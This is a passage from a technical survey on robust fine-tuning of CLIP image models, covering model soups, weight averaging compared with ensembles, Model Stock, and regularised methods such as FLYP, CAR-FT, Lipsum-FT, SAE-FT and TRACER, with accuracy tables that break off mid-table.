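People who fine-tune a model usually do it many times with different settings, keep the version that does best on held-out images and delete the others. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) show in *Model soups* that averaging the weights of several versions often gives a better model than keeping the best one. They call the result a model soup. Like a WiSE-FT model, a soup takes no more compute to run than the original network, but it doesn't need a zero-shot head.

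### Three recipes

All the runs must start from the same pretrained weights. If run $i$ ends at the weights $\theta_i$, the soup made from a set $S$ of runs is

$$\theta_S = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\theta_i.$$

A uniform soup includes every run. A greedy soup includes only the runs that help:

1. Set aside some labelled images for validation (about 2% of the ImageNet training set in these experiments) and rank the models by their accuracy on them.
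2. Start the soup with the best model.
3. Average the next model on the list with those already in the soup, and measure the accuracy of the result.
4. Keep the new model if accuracy is at least as high as before. Otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 to the end of the list.

Suppose models A, B and C score 80.0%, 79.5% and 79.0% on the validation images. The average of A and B scores 80.6%, so the procedure keeps B. Adding C lowers the score to 80.3%, so it leaves C out, and the final soup is the average of A and B. By construction, a greedy soup is never worse than the best single model on the validation images, though it could be on other images.

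A learned soup is a weighted average of the models, with each model's share chosen by gradient descent on the validation images. The shares can also differ between layers. Learning them requires loading all the models into memory at once, which is impractical for very large networks.

### Seventy-two versions of CLIP

In their main experiment, Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet 72 times. Each run started from a linear probe, as in LP-FT, and used randomly chosen settings, including a learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.0001 and a length of 4 to 16 epochs. The zero-shot scores in the table come from *Model Stock* (Jang, Yun and Han, 2024).

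| CLIP ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | Average of the five shift sets |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 63.34 | 48.51 |
| Best single model on ImageNet | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Second-best single model | 79.89 | 43.87 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Learned soup, shares set by layer | 81.37 | 50.87 |
| Output ensemble | 81.19 | 50.77 |
| Greedy output ensemble | 81.90 | 49.44 |

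The greedy soup used only five of the 72 models. It beat the best single model by 0.7 points on ImageNet and 2.9 points under shift. The uniform soup was slightly worse than the best single model on ImageNet but had the highest accuracy under shift. Unlike the best single model, both soups beat the zero-shot model under shift.

The two best single models differ in accuracy by half a point on ImageNet but by four points under distribution shift. Choosing a single model by its ImageNet accuracy therefore risks picking a less robust one, as does choosing a learning rate that way. A soup reduces this risk because it doesn't depend on a single run.

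Averaging just a few models also helps. In a separate experiment with three models that differed only in data augmentation, none scored above 79.1% on ImageNet or 43.8% under distribution shift, but the model made by averaging their weights scored 80.2% and 48.0%.

### The ViT-G soup

The team also made 58 fine-tuned versions of ViT-G/14, a much larger vision transformer pretrained on an enlarged version of JFT. The greedy soup, an average of 14 of these models, scored 90.94% on ImageNet and 85.02% under distribution shift. The ImageNet score was a record in 2022, ahead of CoAtNet-7's 90.88% by about 30 of the 50,000 validation images.

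The record was short-lived. CoCa, a newer image-text model, reached 91.0%, and a greedy soup of BASIC-L models tied it with 90.98%.

Averaging accounts for only a small part of ViT-G's improvement under shift. An earlier fine-tuned version of the model scored 82.06% under shift, and the one of the 58 new models with the best validation accuracy scored 84.38%. Better fine-tuning settings therefore account for 2.3 of the 3.0 points gained, and the soup added the last 0.6. The soup's lead over that single model was still statistically significant on every shift set except ObjectNet.

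### Do soups keep effective robustness?

The CLIP soups clearly have more effective robustness than the best single model. The uniform soup is less accurate than that model on ImageNet, so any rising baseline trend predicts lower accuracy under distribution shift, but its accuracy there is 3.6 points higher. The greedy soup is more accurate both on ImageNet and under shift, so the trend could explain part of its 2.9-point lead under shift. To explain all of it, the trend would have to rise 4.5 points for each point on ImageNet, but on ImageNetV2 it rises only about 1.2 points at this level of accuracy.

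The model soups have almost certainly lost effective robustness compared with the zero-shot model. The greedy soup gained 17.7 points on ImageNet but only 2.2 under distribution shift. An ordinary model that improved as much on ImageNet would gain about 20 points on ImageNetV2 alone.

For the two largest models, we can calculate effective robustness on ImageNetV2 with Andreassen and colleagues' fit:

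| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Trend predicts | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-G, best single model | 90.72 | 83.76 | 83.4 | +0.4 |
| ViT-G, greedy soup | 90.94 | 84.22 | 83.7 | +0.5 |
| BASIC-L, zero-shot | 85.7 | 80.6 | 76.2 | +4.4 |
| BASIC-L, best single model | 90.83 | 84.42 | 83.6 | +0.9 |
| BASIC-L, greedy soup | 90.98 | 84.63 | 83.8 | +0.8 |

On this test set, the soups only move along the trend. The ViT-G soup and the best single model are both about half a point above it, which is within sampling error. The BASIC-L soup and the single BASIC-L model have both lost most of the zero-shot model's surplus over the trend.

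These predictions are for models above 90% on ImageNet, so they extrapolate the fit even further than the earlier ones for CLIP did. The cruder straight line through the raw accuracies would put the ViT-G soup 3.5 points above the trend and the single model 3.3. The amount of effective robustness left is therefore uncertain, but the soup and the single model have about the same amount on either calculation.

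Soups have a larger advantage on some of the other shifts. The BASIC-L soup beats the best single model by 1.9 points on ObjectNet and 1.0 on ImageNet-A, although its ImageNet score is only 0.15 points higher. It is still 2.4 points below the zero-shot model on ObjectNet.

### Averaging weights or averaging outputs

In the CLIP experiment, the output ensembles, which average the models' class scores, did better than the corresponding soups on ImageNet, while the soups did better under shift. Wortsman and colleagues derive an approximation for the difference in loss between the two methods. For two models, with shares $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, it is

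$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{soup}} - \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ens}} \approx \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\left(-\frac{d^2\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{soup}}}{d\alpha^2} + \beta^2\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{Var}_Y\left[\Delta f_Y(x)\right]\right).$$

A negative result favours the soup. The first term in the brackets measures the curvature of the loss between the two models. If the loss forms a valley there, its second derivative is positive and the term favours the soup.

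The second term depends on the variance of $\Delta f_Y(x)$, the difference between the two models' scores for class $Y$, with each class weighted by the probability that the soup gives it. The constant $\beta$ rescales the scores so that these probabilities are realistic. The term never favours the soup, but it is small if the two models agree or the soup is confident.

For example, suppose two models' scores differ by 2 for the first of two classes and by 0 for the second. The variance is 0.6 × 0.4 × 2² = 0.96 if the soup gives the first class a probability of 0.6, but 0.04 if that probability is 0.99. With the two models weighted equally and $\beta = 1$, this term gives the ensemble an advantage of 0.12 in the first case and 0.005 in the second.

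The derivation assumes that the class scores change almost linearly between the two models. The team checked the formula on 21 pairs of CLIP models, using ImageNet and the five shift sets. When they excluded the highest learning rate, 0.0001, the formula's predictions correlated strongly with the actual differences in both loss and error.

The formula doesn't explain why soups should outperform ensembles under shift. Classifiers are usually less confident about unfamiliar images, which ought to help the ensemble. If the approximation still holds under shift, the valley between the models must also become steeper, by enough to outweigh the effect of lower confidence. In Lin and colleagues' theory, weight averaging gives extra weight to the features the models share, which may be another reason.

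The pattern may also be specific to certain pretrained models. In *Self-Soupervision*, Fuller, Green and Shelhamer (2026) fine-tuned a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet images without labels. The ensemble beat the uniform soup on ImageNetV2 (68.7% against 68.0%) as well as on ImageNet, and the two were within 0.2 points of each other on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. The soup was clearly better only on artificially corrupted images.

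### Which models can be averaged?

A shared starting point matters as much for soups as for WiSE-FT. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that averaging the weights of separately pretrained language models gave nearly random performance, while averaging models after continued pretraining worked slightly better than an ensemble.

Even when two models start from the same weights, a high learning rate can move them too far apart to average well. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned one CLIP model at a learning rate of 0.00003 and another at ten times that rate, the error rose along the straight line between their weights. Greedy soups usually leave such models out, but uniform soups include every model. In one of the team's language-model experiments, the best fine-tuned BERT-large model scored 63.1 out of 100 at judging whether sentences were grammatical. The greedy soup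 matched that score, but the uniform soup scored 1.9.

Among models trained at moderate learning rates, averaging helps more when the models differ somewhat. The team measured the angle between the changes that two runs made to the pretrained weights, which would be zero if both runs had moved in the same direction. The larger the angle, the more the averaged model tended to improve on the two models' mean accuracy. Varying the learning rate, data augmentation or random seed produced larger angles.

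Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026), in *Model soups need only one ingredient*, seem to find the opposite. They merged all 2,415 pairs from 70 of the published CLIP models and found that many merged models were worse than the better model of the pair on both ImageNet and the shift sets. They conclude that merging works when the two changes are well aligned, with a small angle between them. A greedy soup that selected models by alignment, without validation images, did about as well as the usual greedy soup.

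The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the teams measured success differently. Averaging a good model with a bad one can easily beat the mean of their accuracies and still be worse than the good one. The 2026 team also used Model Stock, a merging method that moves the weights back towards the pretrained model when the angle is large. Their evidence on angles is fairly thin, since they compare the angles in detail for only one successful and one unsuccessful pair. A reasonable guess is that moderate differences between models help, while very large ones are a sign that averaging may work poorly.

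### Errors that averaging can and can't remove

Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, explain the benefit of differences by splitting the expected squared error of an average of $M$ models into parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \frac{1}{M}\,\text{variance} + \frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{covariance} + \text{locality term}.$$

Bias is the error of the average prediction over all possible runs. Variance measures how much the predictions differ from run to run, and covariance measures how much two runs tend to err in the same direction. When the models' weights are close together, the locality term is small and averaging the weights is nearly the same as averaging the outputs.

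Suppose the variance is 4 and the covariance is 1. Averaging 20 models reduces these two parts from 4 to 0.2 + 0.95 = 1.15. If the runs make similar mistakes and the covariance is 3, the result is 3.05. Ramé and colleagues therefore average independent runs with different settings instead of checkpoints from one run. They keep the settings within a moderate range because extreme ones made the average worse than the individual models.

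Averaging doesn't reduce bias, so it helps with only some shifts. In what Ramé and colleagues call diversity shift, the test images are of kinds that the training data barely cover. Different runs make different errors on these images, and averaging partly cancels them. In a correlation shift, the relationship between images and labels changes. For example, on a set of coloured digits where the link between colour and label reverses at test time, averaging fails because every run learns the same misleading rule.

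The tests used DomainBed, a benchmark of five datasets in which a model trains on images from some sources and is tested on images from another. Each run fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, starting from a linear probe. Single models reached a mean accuracy of 65.6%. Averaging checkpoints from one run raised this to 67.1%, averaging 20 runs to 67.6%, and averaging 60 runs to 68.0%. The best earlier method had reached 66.9%. Averaging within a single run therefore gave 1.5 points of the 2.4-point improvement, and using independent runs added the rest.

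The split also suggests that if every fine-tuning run of CLIP loses the same ability, such as recognising a particular style of drawing, a soup can't restore it however many runs it averages, because the loss is part of the bias. Ramé and colleagues don't make this argument about pretrained abilities, but it fits the results of averaging many nearly identical runs.

Jang and colleagues averaged up to 50 versions of CLIP ViT-B/32 that differed only in their random seeds. A single model scored 79.7% on ImageNet and 46.4% under distribution shift. Averaging five models raised these scores to 80.5% and 48.5%, and averaging all 50 raised them to 80.6% and 48.9%. Most of the gain came from the first five models, and the average of 50 was barely more accurate under shift than the zero-shot model. The uniform soup of 72 varied models reached 51.5% under shift, though this may be partly because some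 of those models were trained at lower learning rates.

### Cost and other limits

Soups require no extra training if someone has already run a large search over settings. Otherwise, 72 runs is a lot of compute for a gain of a few points. Wortsman and colleagues found smaller gains for a model pretrained on ImageNet-22k (the same collection as ImageNet-21k) than for CLIP or ALIGN.

Soups don't improve calibration, which is how closely a model's predicted probabilities match how often it is right. In a comparison of a soup and an output ensemble of 20 CLIP models with different seeds, both improved accuracy, but only the ensemble improved calibration.

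### Adding the pretrained weights

In an appendix, Wortsman and colleagues combine soups with WiSE-FT, which interpolates between the starting and fine-tuned weights. They had noticed that, for models fine-tuned with the same data augmentation, WiSE-FT traced almost the same curve of ImageNet accuracy against accuracy under shift, whatever the other training settings. The soups were beyond this curve, which had looked like the best possible trade-off, and interpolating their weights part of the way back to the starting weights raised accuracy under shift further.

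A soup can also combine the zero-shot weights with those of models fine-tuned on different tasks. The team averaged zero-shot CLIP with versions fine-tuned on six datasets, including ImageNet and sets of food and car photographs, keeping the heads frozen. This raised accuracy by 6.4 points on CIFAR-100, which none of the models had trained on. In Xia's experiments, ordinary fine-tuning on one narrow dataset had nearly destroyed this zero-shot ability.

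Jang and colleagues' method, Model Stock, gets a similar effect from only two runs. It relies on their finding that, in any given layer, runs that differ only in their seeds all move almost the same distance $l$ from the pretrained weights, and the angle $\theta$ between any two of them is almost the same. The runs therefore lie on a thin shell whose centre is the average of infinitely many runs.

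Two runs are enough to estimate how far to move towards that centre. Measure all weights from the pretrained model, so that it is at zero. Let $w_{12}$ be the average of the two runs and $\mu$ the unknown centre. The regular distances and angles imply that $\mu \cdot w_{12} = l^2\cos\theta$ and $|w_{12}|^2 = l^2(1+\cos\theta)/2$. The point $t\,w_{12}$ closest to the centre then has

$$t = \frac{\mu \cdot w_{12}}{|w_{12}|^2} = \frac{2\cos\theta}{1+\cos\theta}.$$

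In each layer, Model Stock mixes the average of the two runs with the pretrained weights, giving the average a share $t$. When the angle between the runs' weight changes is 60 degrees, $t$ is two thirds. At 90 degrees, the changes share no common direction, so $t$ is zero and the layer returns to its pretrained weights. This amounts to applying WiSE-FT to a two-model soup, with each layer's mixing coefficient set without validation data.

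For CLIP ViT-B/32 with a zero-shot head, Model Stock scored 79.9% on ImageNet and 51.0% under distribution shift, compared with 80.4% and 50.8% for a greedy soup chosen from 48 runs. With longer training and stronger augmentation, Model Stock rose to 81.2% on ImageNet but fell to 48.7% under shift, about two points below the greedy soup of 72 models. Model Stock keeps little effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For CLIP ViT-B/16, its surplus there, calculated as before, is 0.8 points, compared with 0.6 for ordinary fine-tuning and 6.7 for the zero-shot model.

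Jang and colleagues attribute the success of soups and WiSE-FT to moving closer to the centre. Their own results cast some doubt on this explanation for accuracy under shift. The table below covers runs merged once at the end of training. Each cell gives ImageNet accuracy, then average accuracy under shift.

| Number of runs | Plain average | Model Stock |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.2 / 47.8 | 80.3 / 50.4 |
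| 3 | 80.4 / 48.2 | 80.4 / 50.2 |
| 4 | 80.5 / 48.5 | 80.5 / 49.8 |

With more runs, Model Stock gets closer to the centre and uses less of the pretrained weights. Its ImageNet accuracy rises slightly, but its accuracy under shift falls. Much of its advantage under shift therefore seems to come from the pretrained weights. Jang and colleagues' maps of the error support this. For every shift set, the best weights they found were between the centre and the pretrained model, and for ImageNet-A they were much nearer the pretrained model than for ImageNetV2.

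*Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Two fine-tuned models scored at most 25.0% on ImageNet-A, their plain average scored 26.0%, and Model Stock scored 32.4%. Using labelled ImageNet-A images to search for the best mixture raised the score to 35.7%, but practitioners usually lack such labels.

### Soups of adapters and soups from one model

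An adapter is a small network that adjusts the features of a frozen pretrained model. *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (Roschkowski, 2025) trains several adapters with random settings on a few images per class and averages their outputs. A Soup-Adapter places these adapters side by side inside one wider adapter, which gives exactly the same output as the ensemble and is still small compared with CLIP. Despite its name, it doesn't average the adapters' weights, so they don't need to be compatible.

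The table shows results for CLIP ViT-L/14@336px with four images per class and six adapters.

| Test set | Zero-shot | Single adapter, average | Soup-Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.5 | 77.5 | 78.7 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.9 | 71.3 | 72.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 61.0 | 59.5 | 60.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.5 | 75.3 | 76.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 87.5 | 88.5 |

The Soup-Adapter is about a point more accurate than the average single adapter on every test set, but still less accurate than the zero-shot model on the three larger shifts. On ImageNetV2, it has 5.3 points of effective robustness, compared with 5.5 for the single adapters and 6.3 for the zero-shot model. The adapters keep most of the zero-shot model's effective robustness, but they improve ImageNet accuracy by only one or two points.

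Fuller and colleagues introduced variety before fine-tuning, by training copies of the pretrained model further with four different self-supervised methods, which need no labels. Soups of the resulting models scored about a point higher than ordinary soups on corrupted images, but practically the same on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues try to avoid a second fine-tuning run. Their method, MonoSoup, uses singular value decomposition to split the change that fine-tuning made to each layer into a few strong directions and many weak ones. It then rescales the two parts separately, by amounts that depend on how the change is spread across directions. Deleting the weak directions entirely made CLIP less accurate on both ImageNet and the shift sets, even when the remaining directions held 95% of the change's energy (the sum of its squared singular values).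 MonoSoup raised average accuracy under shift by about one point for the strongest model they started from, and by up to eight points for models that fine-tuning had damaged more.

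## Constraining the training so that the model keeps what it learned

WiSE-FT and model soups leave fine-tuning unchanged and correct the model afterwards. Other methods change the loss function to limit how far the model departs from its pretrained state during training. The more successful of these constrain what the network computes rather than its weights. Penalising the weights' distance from their starting point does almost nothing. When Nam and colleagues tried this on CLIP ViT-B/16, average accuracy under shift rose only from 57.1% to 57.3%.

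Unless stated otherwise, the figures below are for ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on ImageNet, and averages under distribution shift exclude ObjectNet, which several of the teams did not use.

### The pretraining objective

Ordinary fine-tuning replaces CLIP's contrastive loss with a classification loss. FLYP, which Goyal and colleagues proposed in 2023 under the title *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, keeps the contrastive loss. It turns each label into a caption, such as "a photo of a goldfish", and trains both encoders to match images with captions. For a batch of $B$ images, let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$, and let $\tau$ be a scaling constant. The loss is

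$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right].$$

The first term is small when each image is closest to its own caption, and the second is small when each caption is closest to its own image. After training, the model classifies with the text vectors of the class names, as a zero-shot model does.

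FLYP keeps only some of CLIP's robustness. *TRACER* (Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that FLYP reaches 82.7% accuracy on ImageNet and 60.6% under distribution shift, compared with 59.5% under shift for the zero-shot model. On ImageNet-R, though, accuracy falls from 77.7% to 71.3%. The benefit is larger for ViT-L/14. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) cites 72.8% under shift for FLYP and 65.2% for ordinary fine-tuning.

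So the form of the loss can't be the main thing that keeps CLIP robust. BASIC-L, which Wortsman and colleagues also fine-tuned with a contrastive loss, lost 7.8 points under distribution shift. One likely reason is that the fine-tuning captions only name one of 1,000 classes, whereas the pretraining captions described styles, settings and much else.

### The link between images and text

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Context-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, tested whether fine-tuned CLIP could still tell paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches apart by comparing images with text. The zero-shot model was right 82.5% of the time, but after ordinary fine-tuning it was right only 26.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. The image vectors may have lost the information about style, or they may have kept it and only stopped lining up with the text encoder's vectors.

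Their method, CAR-FT, preserves the model's answers to this kind of question. For each caption template, such as "a sketch of a", they average the text vectors over all the classes, which leaves a vector for the context alone. Comparing an image with these vectors gives a probability for each context. The loss adds a penalty for changing those probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\left[p_{\mathrm{ctx}}(x;\theta_0)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ctx}}(x;\theta)\right].$$

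$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss, $\theta_0$ denotes the pretrained weights, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. If the pretrained model assigns a probability of 90% to "sketch" and 10% to "photo", and the fine-tuned model assigns 50% to each, the divergence is 0.37. Mao and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1.

The fine-tuned model then recognised the four contexts 83.5% of the time. It reached 83.3% on ImageNet and 63.0% under shift, compared with 81.2% and 54.0% for ordinary fine-tuning from the zero-shot head. But the method needs a good pretrained model. With two CLIP variants pretrained on only 15 million image-text pairs, it gained at most 0.3 points under shift.

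Nam and colleagues' Lipsum-FT replaces the context descriptions with gibberish. At every training step it draws 80 random strings of eight tokens (the word fragments that a text encoder reads) and penalises changes in the image's scores against them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} + \frac{\lambda}{2M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(t_m\cdot f_\theta(x) - t_m\cdot f_{\theta_0}(x)\right)^2,$$

where $t_m$ is the text vector of string $m$, $f_\theta(x)$ is the image vector and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

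The strings don't have to mean anything, provided that their vectors cover the directions that matter. If fine-tuning moves the image vector by $\Delta f$, the score against $t_m$ changes by $t_m\cdot\Delta f$. The penalty averages the square of this change over many strings, so it is proportional to $\Delta f^\top C\,\Delta f$, where $C$ is the average of $t_m t_m^\top$. It therefore penalizes moving the image vector, with more weight on directions in which the text vectors extend further. For example, with text vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) and $\lambda$ set to 1, moving the image vector by 0.1 along the first coordinate adds 0.0041 to the penalty, while the same move along the second adds 0.0009.

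Lipsum-FT scored 83.3% on ImageNet and 62.7% under distribution shift. To see what it adds to CAR-FT, Nam and colleagues tested two changes to CAR-FT, separately and together. Their version of CAR-FT scored 43.7% on ImageNet-A. Replacing the divergence with squared error raised this to 49.2%, replacing the fixed templates with random strings raised it to 48.4%, and doing both raised it to 49.9%. Either change alone therefore gave most of the improvement that the two gave together.

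### Evidence against feature distortion in CLIP

Nam and colleagues arrived at Lipsum-FT after finding that Kumar and colleagues' theory of feature distortion fitted their CLIP models badly. Contrary to the theory, fine-tuning did not move the features of in-distribution images farther than those of shifted ones, and on DomainNet it moved them less. Training the head first, as LP-FT does, reduced the movement of the features as the theory predicts, but it did not make the model more robust. LP-FT averaged 53.3% under shift, against 55.6% when the head started at zero and 57.1% when it started from the class names. On DomainNet, with models fine-tuned on photographs and tested on four other styles, the figures were 46.0%, 53.0% and 54.7%.

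This is a fair counterexample to the idea that less movement means more robustness. It is weaker evidence against LP-FT itself, because Kumar and colleagues reported 60.5% for LP-FT with the same model. Nam and colleagues' linear probe was already almost four points worse under shift than Kumar and colleagues' probe, so their LP-FT may have started from a poor head.

As an alternative explanation, they propose that fine-tuning weakens the connection between images and text. They measure this with the energy gap. The energy of an image and a text is minus the dot product of their vectors, and the gap is the mean squared change in energy since pretraining, taken over images and 10,000 random strings:

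$$\mathrm{EnergyGap}(\theta,\theta_0) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\left(E_\theta(x,t) - E_{\theta_0}(x,t)\right)^2.$$

Across the methods compared, models with a smaller gap kept more of their accuracy under distribution shift, relative to their accuracy on the fine-tuning data. Lipsum-FT minimises a sampled version of this gap.

The correlation is real, but it doesn't show that the link with text is the cause. All the robust methods in the comparison pull the model towards the zero-shot model, so many measures of closeness to that model would probably correlate with robustness. A better test is to check whether a penalty that ignores text preserves robustness equally well.

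### The image features

In *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning*, Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2023) train the fine-tuned model to match the pretrained model's features without using text. They are concerned with misleading cues in the training images. For example, if every red admiral butterfly in a dataset sits on a flower, a classifier can learn to predict "red admiral" from the flower.

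Their best version works as follows:

1. Use an activation map to find the patches of an image that contribute most to its label, which are usually on the main object.
2. Replace those patches with the patches from the same positions in another image.
3. Pass the altered image $x'$ through the frozen pretrained encoder and the encoder being trained, and penalise the difference between the two feature vectors.

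The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(x, y) + 30\cdot\mathrm{MSE}\left(f_{\theta_0}(x'),\, f_\theta(x')\right),$$

where MSE is the mean squared error. The altered image has no label, which is sensible because the butterfly may be gone. If the model being trained still produces butterfly features from the flower alone, it will differ from the pretrained model and the penalty will be large.

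The method scored 82.4% on ImageNet and 64.6% under shift. However, a control experiment suggests that masking contributes less to the gain than feature matching does. With the smaller ViT-B/32, and ObjectNet included in the average, ordinary fine-tuning scored 44.2% under shift. Matching features on unaltered images raised this to 51.3%, and matching them on altered images raised it to 53.1%, so about four fifths of the gain came without masking. Replacing random patches instead of the object gave 52.7%, so targeting the object made little difference.

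Morelli and colleagues designed SAE-FT to be more selective about which changes to allow. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that expresses each image vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Many entries have a recognisable meaning, such as "schooner" or "pirate ship". For ViT-B/16, the dictionary has 2,048 entries, and each image may use only 16.

They train the autoencoder on the pretrained model's vectors and then freeze it. During fine-tuning, let $\Delta r$ be the change in an image's vector, $\Delta s$ the change in its dictionary coefficients and $D$ the matrix that turns coefficients back into a vector. The loss is

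$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} + \lambda_1\|\Delta r - D\,\Delta s\|^2 + \frac{\lambda_2}{p}\sum_{k\,\text{new}}|s_k|,$$

where $p$ is the size of the dictionary and the sum covers the entries that the image uses now but did not use before. The first penalty keeps changes within what the dictionary can express. The second discourages new entries, and because an image always has 16, it also discourages dropping old ones. Changing the strength of an existing entry costs nothing. In one example, the zero-shot model mistook a pirate ship for a schooner. After SAE-FT, the "pirate ship" entry was stronger than the "schooner" entry, and the model got the image right.

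Ordinary fine-tuning preserved 19% of the dictionary entries that images had used, WiSE-FT 43% and SAE-FT 78%. SAE-FT scored 82.9% on ImageNet and 64.6% under distribution shift, but a plain penalty on the squared length of $\Delta r$, with no autoencoder, scored 82.8% and 64.5%. Morelli and colleagues acknowledge that the difference is marginal and present interpretability as the main advantage. The autoencoder may help more where CLIP performs poorly before fine-tuning. On iWildCam, SAE-FT scored 38.1 on new cameras and the plain penalty 34.7, though the SAE-FT runs had a standard deviation of 1.6.

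Both controls suggest that most of the benefit comes from keeping the image vectors near their pretrained values, and that neither the masks nor the dictionary adds much on ImageNet. Text also seems unnecessary for this benefit, since the plain penalty ignores it and still does slightly better than Lipsum-FT, although different teams trained the models.

### A teacher that moves with the model

TRACER, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues' method, combines FLYP's loss with a penalty for departing from a "teacher" network:

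$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{contrastive}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distill}}.$$

The distillation term compares the two networks' vectors directly, and also their similarities between images and texts. The teacher is an average of the weights the model has had so far in training:

$$\psi_t = (1-\omega_t)\,\psi_{t-1} + \omega_t\,\theta_t,\qquad \omega_t = \frac{\kappa(t)}{\sum_{j\le t}\kappa(j)}.$$

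The function $\kappa$ is U-shaped, so the weights from the beginning and end of training count most in the average. An exponential moving average would gradually approach the model, leaving little difference to penalise. In the reported measurements, the U-shaped average stayed farther from the model.

The pretrained weights soon become a small part of this teacher. If the teacher updates at each of 25,000 steps, they end up as only about 0.3% of it, while the first tenth of training accounts for about 20% in total. The teacher therefore anchors the model more to an early stage of fine-tuning than to the pretrained model.

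To motivate the design, the team analyse a linear image encoder with a frozen text encoder. Their formulas have a consequence for all the methods that match features. Suppose the teacher is the fixed pretrained model and the penalty has strength $\lambda$. The final weights are then

$$W = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,W_0 + \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,W_{\mathrm{FT}},$$

where $W_0$ holds the pretrained weights and $W_{\mathrm{FT}}$ the ordinarily fine-tuned ones. This is exactly WiSE-FT with a mixing coefficient of $1/(1+\lambda)$. In a linear model, then, constraining the features during training and interpolating afterwards are the same operation. Real networks aren't linear, but it would be surprising if the two kinds of method had entirely separate benefits.

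Asadollahzadeh and colleagues object to a fixed teacher because it keeps the model from reaching the best solution for the new task. They prove that, with the moving teacher, the linear model does reach it in the directions that the training data span. But ordinary fine-tuning does too, and both methods leave the other directions unchanged, so the theorem can't explain why TRACER is more robust. The added robustness must come from stopping training before the model reaches that solution, or from the nonlinearity of real networks.

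TRACER does well, with 82.8% on ImageNet and 65.5% under shift. The team credit the moving teacher with a 5.9-point advantage over a fixed one. But on every shifted set, their scores for the fixed teacher match, to rounding, those Nam and colleagues published for a model trained with the ordinary classification loss. If these are the same results, the models being compared differ in their main loss as well as their teacher.

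### Simplicity

The last method doesn't refer to the pretrained model at all. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, penalise complicated behaviour between training images. They blend two images in varying proportions, record how the network's output changes along the way and fit a polynomial to it:

$$P(u) = \sum_{k=0}^{K} c_k\,T_k(2u-1),$$

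where $u$ is the share of one image in the blend and $T_k$ is the Chebyshev polynomial of degree $k$, a standard building block for stable curve fitting. The effective degree is $\sum_k k|c_k|$, and the training loss adds a multiple of its average over pairs of images. An output of $0.5 + 0.3\,T_1$ is a straight line with an effective degree of 0.3. Adding a small wiggle, $0.1\,T_4$, raises it to 0.7.

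For CLIP ViT-B/16, the penalty raised ImageNet accuracy from 81.4% to 82.2% and average accuracy under distribution shift from 54.6% to 56.4%. It also helped image classifiers trained from scratch, so it is better seen as a general aid to learning than as a way to preserve what a model learned in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues note that the penalty can fail when the simpler cues in the data are the less reliable ones.

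### The methods side by side

The table collects the published scores for CLIP ViT-B/16. The averages omit ObjectNet, and the last column applies Andreassen and colleagues' fit for ImageNetV2 to the unrounded scores where available.

| Method | Scores from | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | A | ObjectNet | Average | Effective robustness on V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Asadollahzadeh and colleagues | 68.3 | 61.9 | 77.7 | 48.3 | 50.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | +6.5 |
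| Ordinary fine-tuning | Xiao and colleagues | 80.7 | 70.4 | 64.0 | 45.1 | 35.2 | 49.1 | 53.7 | +0.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Nam and colleagues | 82.8 | 72.6 | 68.5 | 48.0 | 39.2 | – | 57.1 | +0.3 |
| WiSE-FT, $\alpha = 0.5$ | Wortsman and colleagues | 81.7 | 72.8 | 78.7 | 53.9 | 52.2 | 57.3 | 64.4 | +1.9 |
| FLYP | Asadollahzadeh and colleagues | 82.7 | 72.8 | 71.3 | 49.9 | 48.5 | 54.8 | 60.6 | +0.5 |
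| CAR-FT | Mao and colleagues | 83.3 | 74.0 | 75.4 | 53.0 | 49.5 | 32.6* | 63.0 | +1.0 |
| CAR-FT, repeated | Nam and colleagues | 83.2 | 73.0 | 71.3 | 49.5 | 43.7 | – | 59.4 | +0.2 |
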